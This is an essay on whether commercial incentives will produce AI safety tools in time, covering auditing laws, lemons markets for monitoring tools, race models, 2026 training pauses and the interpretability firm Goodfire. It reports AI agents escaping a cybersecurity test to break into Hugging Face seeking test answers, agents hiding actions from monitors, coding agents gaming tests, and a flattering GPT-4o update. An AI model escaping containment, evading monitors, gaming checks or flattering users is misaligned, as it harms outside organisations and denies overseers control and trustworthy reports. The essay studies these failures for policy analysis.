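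California's SB 813 creates a system for approving auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. By January 2028 a state agency must set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the technologies and methods they would use, according to the text of the law on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so an auditor could propose interpretability research. An earlier version gave more encouragement for such work. It would have created an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and reflected emerging best practices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law defines an audit in terms of the controls needed to comply with state law.

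Companies may still buy these audits for commercial reasons. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This makes an audit worth paying for, but a company that mainly wants evidence for court has little reason to choose the most thorough one. CIO Dive reports that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Even honest, independent auditors could miss a hidden failure if they have no method for finding it.

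A thorough investigation can also be expensive. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office says METR used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. An auditor that can't afford this would have to charge the developer much more, accept the developer's help or investigate less thoroughly.

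The EU AI Act goes furthest towards giving regulators access to the model itself. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Source code shows how a company trains and runs a model, but not what the billions of numbers produced by training represent. To work that out, experts would also need access to those numbers and methods for interpreting them.

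The act could still increase demand for such methods. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If interpretability became reliable enough to count as state of the art, providers might have to use it. This would help spread a method that already works, but it gives companies less reason to fund the years of research needed to develop one.

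The White House accord has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could meet those terms by checking who approved a release and whether staff followed company procedures, without examining the model's internals. Any tools that result from the Illinois or EU rules will be evidence of what companies do under rules written for AI. The accord comes closer to showing what they do voluntarily, but they made their promises alongside the president, so their reasons may have been political as well as commercial.

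## Failures that buyers cannot see

Suppose a company tries two coding agents on the same 100 tasks. The first completes 80 and reports that it couldn't do the other 20. The second also completes 80, but for 15 of the other 20 it writes code that passes the tests without doing the job, and it reports only 5 failures. If the company looks only at the test results, it sees scores of 80 and 95 and buys the second agent.

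The two agents do what the customer wants equally often, but the second appears to do so more often. In this case demand makes the problem worse, because a developer that trains its agent to admit failure loses the sale. This counts against premise 3, that the tools buyers demand will catch the dangerous failures.

### Who notices and who pays

Whether the market corrects a fault depends largely on whether customers notice it in ordinary use and whether they suffer most of the harm. The table sorts some invented cases.

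| | Customer bears most of the cost | Other people bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer notices | An agent deletes a design firm's files | A clinic's chatbot leaks patients' records, and a newspaper reports it |
| Customer doesn't notice | A chatbot flatters a café owner about a bad expansion plan; an agent hides its mistakes in a company's accounts | An agent that behaves well in every test one day shuts down a regional power grid |

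The design firm will buy protection without encouragement. The clinic knows about the leak, but its patients suffer most, so its spending on protection depends on lawsuits, regulators and whether patients leave. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, describes the same problem in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). People might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own computers from viruses, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

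The café owner and the company with the faulty accounts are losing their own money, and they would pay to stop it if they knew. A good way to detect these faults could therefore create its own market. The power grid is a harder case because everyone would notice the blackout, but too late, and better detection alone wouldn't give the customer much reason to pay to prevent harm to others.

Sometimes the customer wants behaviour that harms other people. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* reports that xAI's chatbot Grok produced over 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women, after users asked it to alter pictures of real people. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. The essay uses the case to argue that financial and legal pressure makes companies act. It did here, but the pressure didn't come from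 Grok's users.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised even bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened other signals that limited flattery.

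The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update anyway. Users soon shared absurd examples of the flattery, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

Users rewarded the flattery with their approval, first in training and then in the trial. Public complaints got it corrected within days, faster than any court or regulator would have acted. But this happened only because the flattery was so crude that people recognised it and compared examples. Someone reading only their own conversation might have felt understood. A milder version could have earned the same approval with far fewer complaints, so public complaints probably remove only the flattery that users recognise.

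### Safety that customers can see

The critic who replied to Aschenbrenner on LessWrong had raised this problem two years earlier. The critic agreed that safety matters commercially, but thought customers would reward a system for appearing to do what they want. That gives a developer less reason to make sure the system really does so, or still will once it is much more powerful. Companies would work hard to avoid another embarrassment like the Bing chatbot's threats, but would have much less reason to study deception or whether a model can tell when it is being tested.

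The critic also worried that a company relying on training with human ratings might wrongly conclude that its models were safe. This training can stop a chatbot from saying embarrassing things, but it may not work on more powerful systems. The critic therefore wanted outsiders to concentrate on the problems that customers weren't asking about, since those were more likely to be neglected.

Aschenbrenner's defender expected outside pressure to include tests harder to fool than an ordinary customer's judgement. The defender thus conceded the critic's point about customers, and also assumed that such tests would exist. But a government can't require a test for deception that nobody has developed.

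One argument for relying more on the market is that early forms of hidden failure now appear in paid work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites research in which leading models, during training on coding tasks, learned to subvert the tests instead of fixing the code. A company that buys code cares about this because the broken code will eventually fail for its users. After that happens, the company will start asking vendors how they detect cheating. If Hobbhahn is right that tools transfer between problems, the tools vendors build in response might also help detect more serious deception.

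This is a good argument for expecting some demand, but customers may see only a small part of the problem. In the research that Catalini and colleagues cite, the cheating was visible only because a second model monitored the first one's written reasoning. They also cite Google's surveys of software teams, in which greater AI use is associated with less stable software, even though people feel more productive. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that a team can get worse results without blaming its tools.

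As with flattery, retraining an agent until customers stop complaining might remove only the cheating they recognise and leave the product with hidden faults.

### Lemons among monitoring tools

A customer who worries about hidden failures can buy a tool to look for them, but then has to judge the tool. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price, and as they leave the market, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

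Suppose half the monitoring tools on sale work. A working tool is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $60,000 to supply, while a broken one is worth nothing and costs $5,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most $50,000, the average value. Vendors of working tools would lose at least $10,000 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers eventually realise that only broken tools remain and stop buying. The $40,000 of value that each working tool would have created is lost.

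The market can survive if more than 60% of the tools work, because buyers will then pay more than $60,000. But at 70%, when buyers would pay up to $70,000, a vendor can make at most $10,000 from a working tool and up to $65,000 from a broken one. The larger profit attracts more vendors of broken tools, which lowers the share of working tools.

In one of Akerlof's examples, the market disappears even though every car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. At any price, owners offer only the cars worth less than that to them. If quality is spread evenly, the average car on offer is worth at most half the price to its owner, and therefore at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

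Akerlof also lists institutions that help with this problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A guarantee works well when the buyer will find out if the product is bad. Suppose a vendor charges $80,000 for a tool that is supposed to detect deception, and promises to pay the buyer $100,000 if it turns out not to work. A broken tool costs the vendor $5,000 to supply. If buyers always found out, the vendor would lose $25,000 on each broken tool. But if buyers have only a 5% chance of ever finding out, the guarantee costs the vendor an average of $5,000 per sale, which leaves a profit of $70,000. The payment would have to exceed $1.5 million to make selling broken tools unprofitable.

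Brand names have the same weakness. They protect buyers because disappointed customers can stop buying from the company, but customers who never discover a failure have no reason to stop.

### What computer security tried

Anderson used Akerlof's argument to explain why bad computer security products tend to drive out good ones even when vendors compete. A later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), points out that users who can't tell good antivirus programs from bad might as well buy one for $10 as a better one for $20. Anderson adds that the person choosing the product often isn't the one who suffers when it fails. Managers knowingly buy inferior products from famous suppliers to reduce their risk of being fired if something goes wrong.

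Spending more doesn't necessarily solve this. In Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud, American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while British customers had to prove that the bank was wrong. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. Similarly, a rising budget for AI monitoring could be a poor sign of whether the monitoring works.

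Sometimes the seller doesn't know how good the product is either. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Tyler Moore call this worse than a lemons market, because vendors can't honestly vouch for products whose security they can't measure. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that buyers and sellers are usually both ignorant. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This may describe the market for interpretability tools better than Akerlof's model does. A vendor that has never tested its deception detector on a model that was actually deceptive can sincerely believe the detector works.

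Unlike second-hand cars, copies of a program are usually identical, so one good test can inform every buyer. *Interesting paper on the economics of security* (Leichter, 2007) quotes an objection to Anderson that each used car is unique, which makes it impossible to judge in advance. If testing a monitoring tool costs $25,000 and half the tools are broken, a buyer would need two tests on average to find one that works. The tool costs at least $60,000, so the total would be at least $110,000, which is more than the tool is worth. Ten buyers who shared the tests would pay $5,000 each for them.

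Governments tried to organise this kind of testing. Under a US scheme called the Orange Book, government employees evaluated products for government use. According to Anderson and Moore, the evaluators were so cautious and slow that products were often too out of date to use by the time they were approved. The scheme's successor, the Common Criteria, mostly used commercial laboratories paid by the vendors. Vendors looked for the most lenient laboratory, and the authorities hesitated to revoke a laboratory's licence because a scandal might damage confidence in the scheme. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory.

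A certificate can even be a bad sign. Anderson and Moore report that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor, probably because dubious companies had more reason to buy a certificate. Illinois's ban on paying AI auditors according to their findings reduces the temptation to go easy on a developer, but an auditor might still do so in the hope of being hired again.

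Disclosure seems to have worked better. When researchers published software flaws, vendors fixed them faster. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. Some companies also began buying reports of previously unknown flaws. The price of a new flaw could give software buyers a rough measure of a program's security, since flaws in a well-built program should be harder to find. Anderson and Moore warn that a company trading in these reports might profit from leaking them to attackers.

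The evidence on laws that make companies disclose data breaches is weaker. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) cites an estimate that they reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. The estimate comes from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which also notes that corporate breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts. If the share was 35% and the whole reduction came from those thefts, the laws prevented about 17% of them. But customers who are warned can protect themselves, so thefts could fall without any company improving its security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) concludes that the laws' effectiveness is far from settled.

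*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* predicts that AI safety will follow the path of cybersecurity, where expensive breaches led to a large industry of protective products. But stolen data often turns up for sale and a ransom demand is hard to miss, while a model that deceives its developer might leave customers with nothing comparable to complain about.

### Risk that nobody prices

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends the lemons problem from tools to the work that agents do. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of having an agent carry out a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience, and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was good. This may explain why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can check them in seconds, while a year-long business strategy is much harder to check.

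A company will pay for checking only up to the amount that failure would cost it. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Deploying agents on these tasks can be profitable even when it does harm overall, because the company gets the savings immediately and other people may bear the cost much later. Buyers can't distinguish carefully checked work from unchecked work, so they choose the cheaper work, which is unchecked.

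Their model describes how much effort, *v*, each company puts into checking when some of the benefit goes to others:

κ′(v) = ϑM

Here κ′(v) is the cost of a little more checking, *M* is the harm it prevents across the whole economy, and ϑ is the share of that harm the company would have paid for. The total cost would be lowest if ϑ were 1. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the effort and *M* is constant, a company that bears a tenth of the harm does a tenth of the checking it should.

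The obvious way to save money is to have one AI model check another, but models with similar training may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 5% of tasks. If a second model catches 90% of them and the two fail independently, 0.5% of tasks will contain an undetected mistake. If the second model instead misses all of the 60% of mistakes that come from shared blind spots, and catches 90% of the others, the figure is 3.2%. A customer who assumes independence will then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than six.

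Catalini and colleagues want laws that make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. They also argue that governments should treat interpretability as essential public infrastructure and fund open-source work on it. They want public money for evaluation tools and records of rare failures, since companies would otherwise keep these to themselves.

Their argument is theoretical, and much of it depends on the assumption that reliable checking will continue to require scarce human expertise. A good interpretability method might reduce that need. They also expect companies that can verify and insure agents' work to make large profits, and they advise investors to fund them. The case for public money is therefore strongest where a failure is hidden and mostly harms outsiders. Where an undetected mistake would cost the buyer a lot, a private company has good reason to sell a solution if it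 can prove that the solution works.

### Evidence that buyers can tell

Sales of monitoring tools don't show whether buyers can tell good ones from bad. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* repeats the common argument that revenue is a reality check because people buy what they want. Revenue does show that customers want protection from deception, but they might pay just as much for a tool that doesn't provide it.

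An individual buyer's experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose an agent causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, and each buyer gives it 2,000 tasks a year. A buyer without a monitor has about an 18% chance of at least one failure that year. A monitor that prevents half of these failures reduces the chance to about 10%. Most buyers will see no failures either way and may conclude that their monitor works, or that they don't need one. But across 1,000 buyers, there would be about 200 failures without the monitor and 100 with it. Buyers could detect that difference by sharing incident records, but only for failures that somebody eventually notices.

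To test whether tools catch failures that nobody would otherwise notice, researchers could train models to have known hidden faults, such as cheating only when a task is too hard, and ask vendors to find the faults without telling them which models have them. They should include healthy models too, because a tool that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A tool that failed this test would be hard to defend, but passing would still be incomplete evidence that a tool works, because planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

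If buyers can judge these tools, the ones that find more of the planted faults should gain customers or sell at higher prices after the results are published. Insurers might offer discounts for particular tools and keep offering them after seeing several years of claims. Certified tools should also do better than uncertified ones in tests that the vendors neither chose nor paid for.

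## Competition, accidents and timing

A company may want good tools, know which ones work, and still release its next AI model before they are ready. Premise 4 is that the tools arrive before anyone needs them. Competition makes this less likely, because a developer that waits for a better monitor gives its rivals time to get ahead.

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new model. Each can release it now or wait six months to build better tools. The table gives invented profits, with the developer's own first and its rival's second.

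| | Rival delays | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Developer rushes | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If the rival delays, the developer earns 14 by rushing and 10 by delaying. If the rival rushes, the developer earns 7 by rushing and 4 by delaying. Each developer therefore rushes whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 7 when they could have earned 10 by both delaying. They may still build the tools later, but the models that needed them will already be in use.

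Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyse games of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They expect each company to be more cautious if it trusts the other to be cautious too. With the profits in the table, that trust isn't enough, because a developer gains 4 by rushing if it is sure its rival will delay, compared with 3 if it is sure its rival will rush.

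### What would make waiting pay

Developers that expect to compete over later models too have more reason to wait. Each could wait until the other rushes, and then rush in every later round. A developer that breaks this arrangement earns 14 once and 7 in every later round, instead of 10 in every round. It does better by waiting if profit in the next round is worth at least 4/7, or about 57%, as much to it as the same profit now. A developer that sees a 50% chance of the race ending before the next round would rush.

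If the other developer needed an extra round to notice, the figure would rise to about 76%. Rivals can easily see a release but not how much testing came before it, so a reliable way to verify each other's safety work would make the arrangement easier to keep. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round, giving companies less reason to cooperate.

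Liability changes the result if a developer that rushes expects to pay more than 4 in damages. If it expected to pay 3.5, it would still rush, but only if its rival delayed. If claimants had a one-in-four chance of winning, damages would have to exceed 16, which is more than a developer earns by rushing alone.

Customers could have the same effect by preferring the cautious developer. If they moved 5 of profit from a lone rusher to its rival, each would earn 9, and both developers would do better to delay. But customers would have to know which developer had been cautious, and they would have no cautious developer to reward if both rushed.

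The advantage of being early may also be smaller than assumed in the table. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

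### How a close rival reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

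A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At full enmity, when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

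The table uses the model's formulas with μ set at 1.5, so a team can gain at most 1.5 from skill and 1 from dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster: two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe.

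The model assumes one winner and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Extra teams can lower the risk of disaster when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. But the model gives a reason to distinguish publishing capabilities from publishing evidence of safety work. The first shows rivals how close the race is, while the second could build the trust that Askell and colleagues describe.

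### Learning from accidents

Developers wouldn't need every tool in advance if they could learn from small accidents. After PocketOS lost its database, for example, any company that used coding agents could see why it should restrict the agents' access. In Decker's account, aviation became safer in roughly this way. The process works when people notice the accident, find its cause and spread the fix before something much worse happens.

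Relying on accidents to prompt fixes fails if the first accident is too large to recover from. Askell and colleagues warn that a "wait and see" approach leaves the public exposed to irreversible failures, which become more likely as people rely on AI in more areas. In Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, Holden Karnofsky doubts that society could adapt to risks as they happen if AI progress became explosive. He also expects some misbehaviour to get fixes that only appear to work. Karnofsky's wife works at Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

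Learning from accidents can also fail because AI improves faster than the fixes do. If a fix takes a year to develop and the damage from the worst possible accident doubles every six months, that damage will be four times as large when the fix arrives. If the fix takes three years, the damage will be 64 times as large. The fix may also have stopped working by then. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

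A finished fix helps only once people install it. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Updated versions came out only after OpenAI told the developers about the flaw.

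Tests like this let a company learn without waiting for an accident. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It did this after real agents had already escaped, but a company could run the same exercise before its first accident. Deciding what to test is difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act too early, but leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. A company deciding which tools to build has a similar problem, and more reason to wait if its rivals are moving quickly.

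### Seat belts before and after 1966

Carmakers had a much better chance to learn from accidents. Crashes were frequent and easy to see, no single crash threatened the industry, and many of the victims were the people who had bought the cars.

Ford tried selling safety in 1956. It gave its cars stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to injure the driver's chest, and charged extra for seat belts and padded dashboards. Most buyers didn't order the belts, and Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell, although buyers may have preferred Chevrolet's styling and new V8 engine.

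By 1964 the big American carmakers fitted front lap belts as standard, but Wisconsin and other states had already begun to require them. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968. In the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one, and the share didn't reach half until around 1990, after states began requiring people to wear them. Airbags also spread slowly. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, and they became compulsory in new cars in the late 1990s.

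Companies therefore offered a useful safety device without a federal law, but most drivers didn't use it until more than 30 years and several laws later. Demand for safety could change, and government crash-test ratings, which began in the late 1970s, gave carmakers safety ratings to advertise. An AI provider can update a model for all its customers in a day, while an old car may stay on the road for 15 years, so an AI fix would probably spread faster than safety improvements in cars did. The car industry is a better guide to how long companies and customers can take to decide that a precaution is worth paying for.

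### Who paid for the escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days and accessed five of its customers' datasets. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government portal. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

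Hugging Face had to investigate an attack by AI agents it had not deployed. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive decided against suing. But a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, and California sued in November.

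OpenAI says the attack didn't affect customer data or commercial services, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, so its customers had little reason to complain. But the agents did affect part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the company had a selfish reason to stop further escapes as well as a duty to outsiders.

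### The pauses

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

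On 20 September another research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

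Anthropic's decisions follow a less clear pattern. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. But in August Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

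On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, with Anthropic starting the first stage of training its next flagship model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

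### Did the costs reach the companies?

On one reading, the incidents of 2026 support premise 4. OpenAI wrote that its stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. OpenAI took both measures before any court had ordered it to. The companies also slowed down at about the same time, contrary to the prediction of the one-round game. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when nobody may overtake, except that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

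The second incident also suggests that OpenAI had learned something. California alleges in its complaint, which no court has tested, that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes and that people stopped the training run about two hours later. That is much faster than the two and a half days at Hugging Face, though the incidents were too different for an exact comparison. The response may still have been slower than OpenAI intended, because the procedure it had published in August required staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

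On the other reading, OpenAI didn't act until outsiders had been harmed. It was already monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not all training and other activity in which models used tools. The odd traffic among its test agents in June had been a warning, yet the company expanded its monitoring only after the attack. The expansion didn't close every gap. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

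The second reading better explains the timing of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI did incur costs, but mostly from repairing its own systems after the attack, and the prospect of those costs hadn't been enough to prevent the attack. The pauses were also short. Two weeks or 11 days is long enough to isolate a test environment or extend a monitor to more models, but even six weeks is very little time for mechanistic interpretability, which Amodei estimated in 2025 would take five to ten years.

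Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a company will act early, because no incident caused it, but it isn't clear that commercial incentives did either. Karnofsky suggests asking whether a company could justify a decision "by just wanting to commercialize successfully", and in this case it perhaps could. The article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. The rise is weak evidence, since a stockbroker recommended the shares and they joined a major index that same day. The article also cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit AI developers financially because each improvement costs so much more than the last.

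Some of the pressure came from employees. Many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A company that slows down to keep its staff is protecting its business, but as Karnofsky points out about such decisions, slowing down has this benefit only because enough people care about the risk.

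### Asking for a rule

The developers don't think they can manage the race alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November Amodei called for laws that would let the government block dangerous training or releases, and for a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as developers proved their safeguards.

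Two developers in the race game would ask for the same thing, because each prefers 10 to 7 but can't get 10 by delaying alone. They might instead agree to slow down together, but competition law can treat such an agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Self-regulation also seems to need government support. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

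David Sacks gives a less flattering explanation, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and companies with many small custom models can't. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that businesses lose influence over issues the public cares about. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit from a rule, the developers could still be right that they need one. Neither explanation does much to support the idea that market returns alone will produce the tools in time.

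Eleven weeks after Amodei's September call, there was still no federal law. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will find it harder to keep waiting than it did during any of the pauses in 2026.

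## The market for interpretability tools

Investors have put $207 million into Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells mechanistic interpretability. This shows that some people expect premise 1 to hold for interpretability. Whether it already holds depends on sales, because customers usually want a tool to pay for itself much sooner than the ten years an investor can wait for a profit.

| Date | Event | Amount |
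|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | First funding round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners | $7 million |
| April 2025 | Second round, led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors | $50 million |
| February 2026 | Third round, led by B Capital | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI considers buying the company | More than $5 billion, but no deal |

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is weak evidence of commercial demand. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making black-box networks understandable and steerable. He gave the responsible development of powerful AI as his reason. Anthropic contributed only $1 million of the $50 million, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* on the Chinese technology news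 site IT之家.

OpenAI came closer to acting like a customer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家 adds that a senior OpenAI manager proposed either a purchase or another commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. The story relies on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, a developer that had just had a serious accident was considering paying four times Goodfire's February valuation.

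Goodfire's funding announcements do not include revenue figures. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente, which builds AI models for healthcare, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, but a partner might be paying for a product or sharing research costs.

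### What Goodfire's platform does

Goodfire's first pitch, described by Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, was a debugging tool that would reduce retraining and trial and error with prompts. Its current platform, Silico, covers more of a model's development. A hospital might use it on a model that diagnoses heart disease from ultrasound videos but does badly on videos from a second hospital:

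1. Silico runs videos from both hospitals through the model and records its internal activity.
2. It separates that activity into features and looks for what each one responds to.
3. It tests which features affect the diagnosis. One might respond to a label that the first hospital's scanner prints in the corner of the screen.
4. The developers change the training data, or what the training rewards, so that the model relies on the movement of the heart instead.
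5. They repeat the tests, and can leave a detector running to warn them if the fault returns.

An AI agent plans and runs many of the experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. For the third step, SiliconANGLE describes a method that removes parts of a model one at a time. If removing a part doesn't change the output, that part probably wasn't involved. Goodfire has examined a real model of this kind, EchoJEPA, to see which features represented the heart's anatomy and motion.

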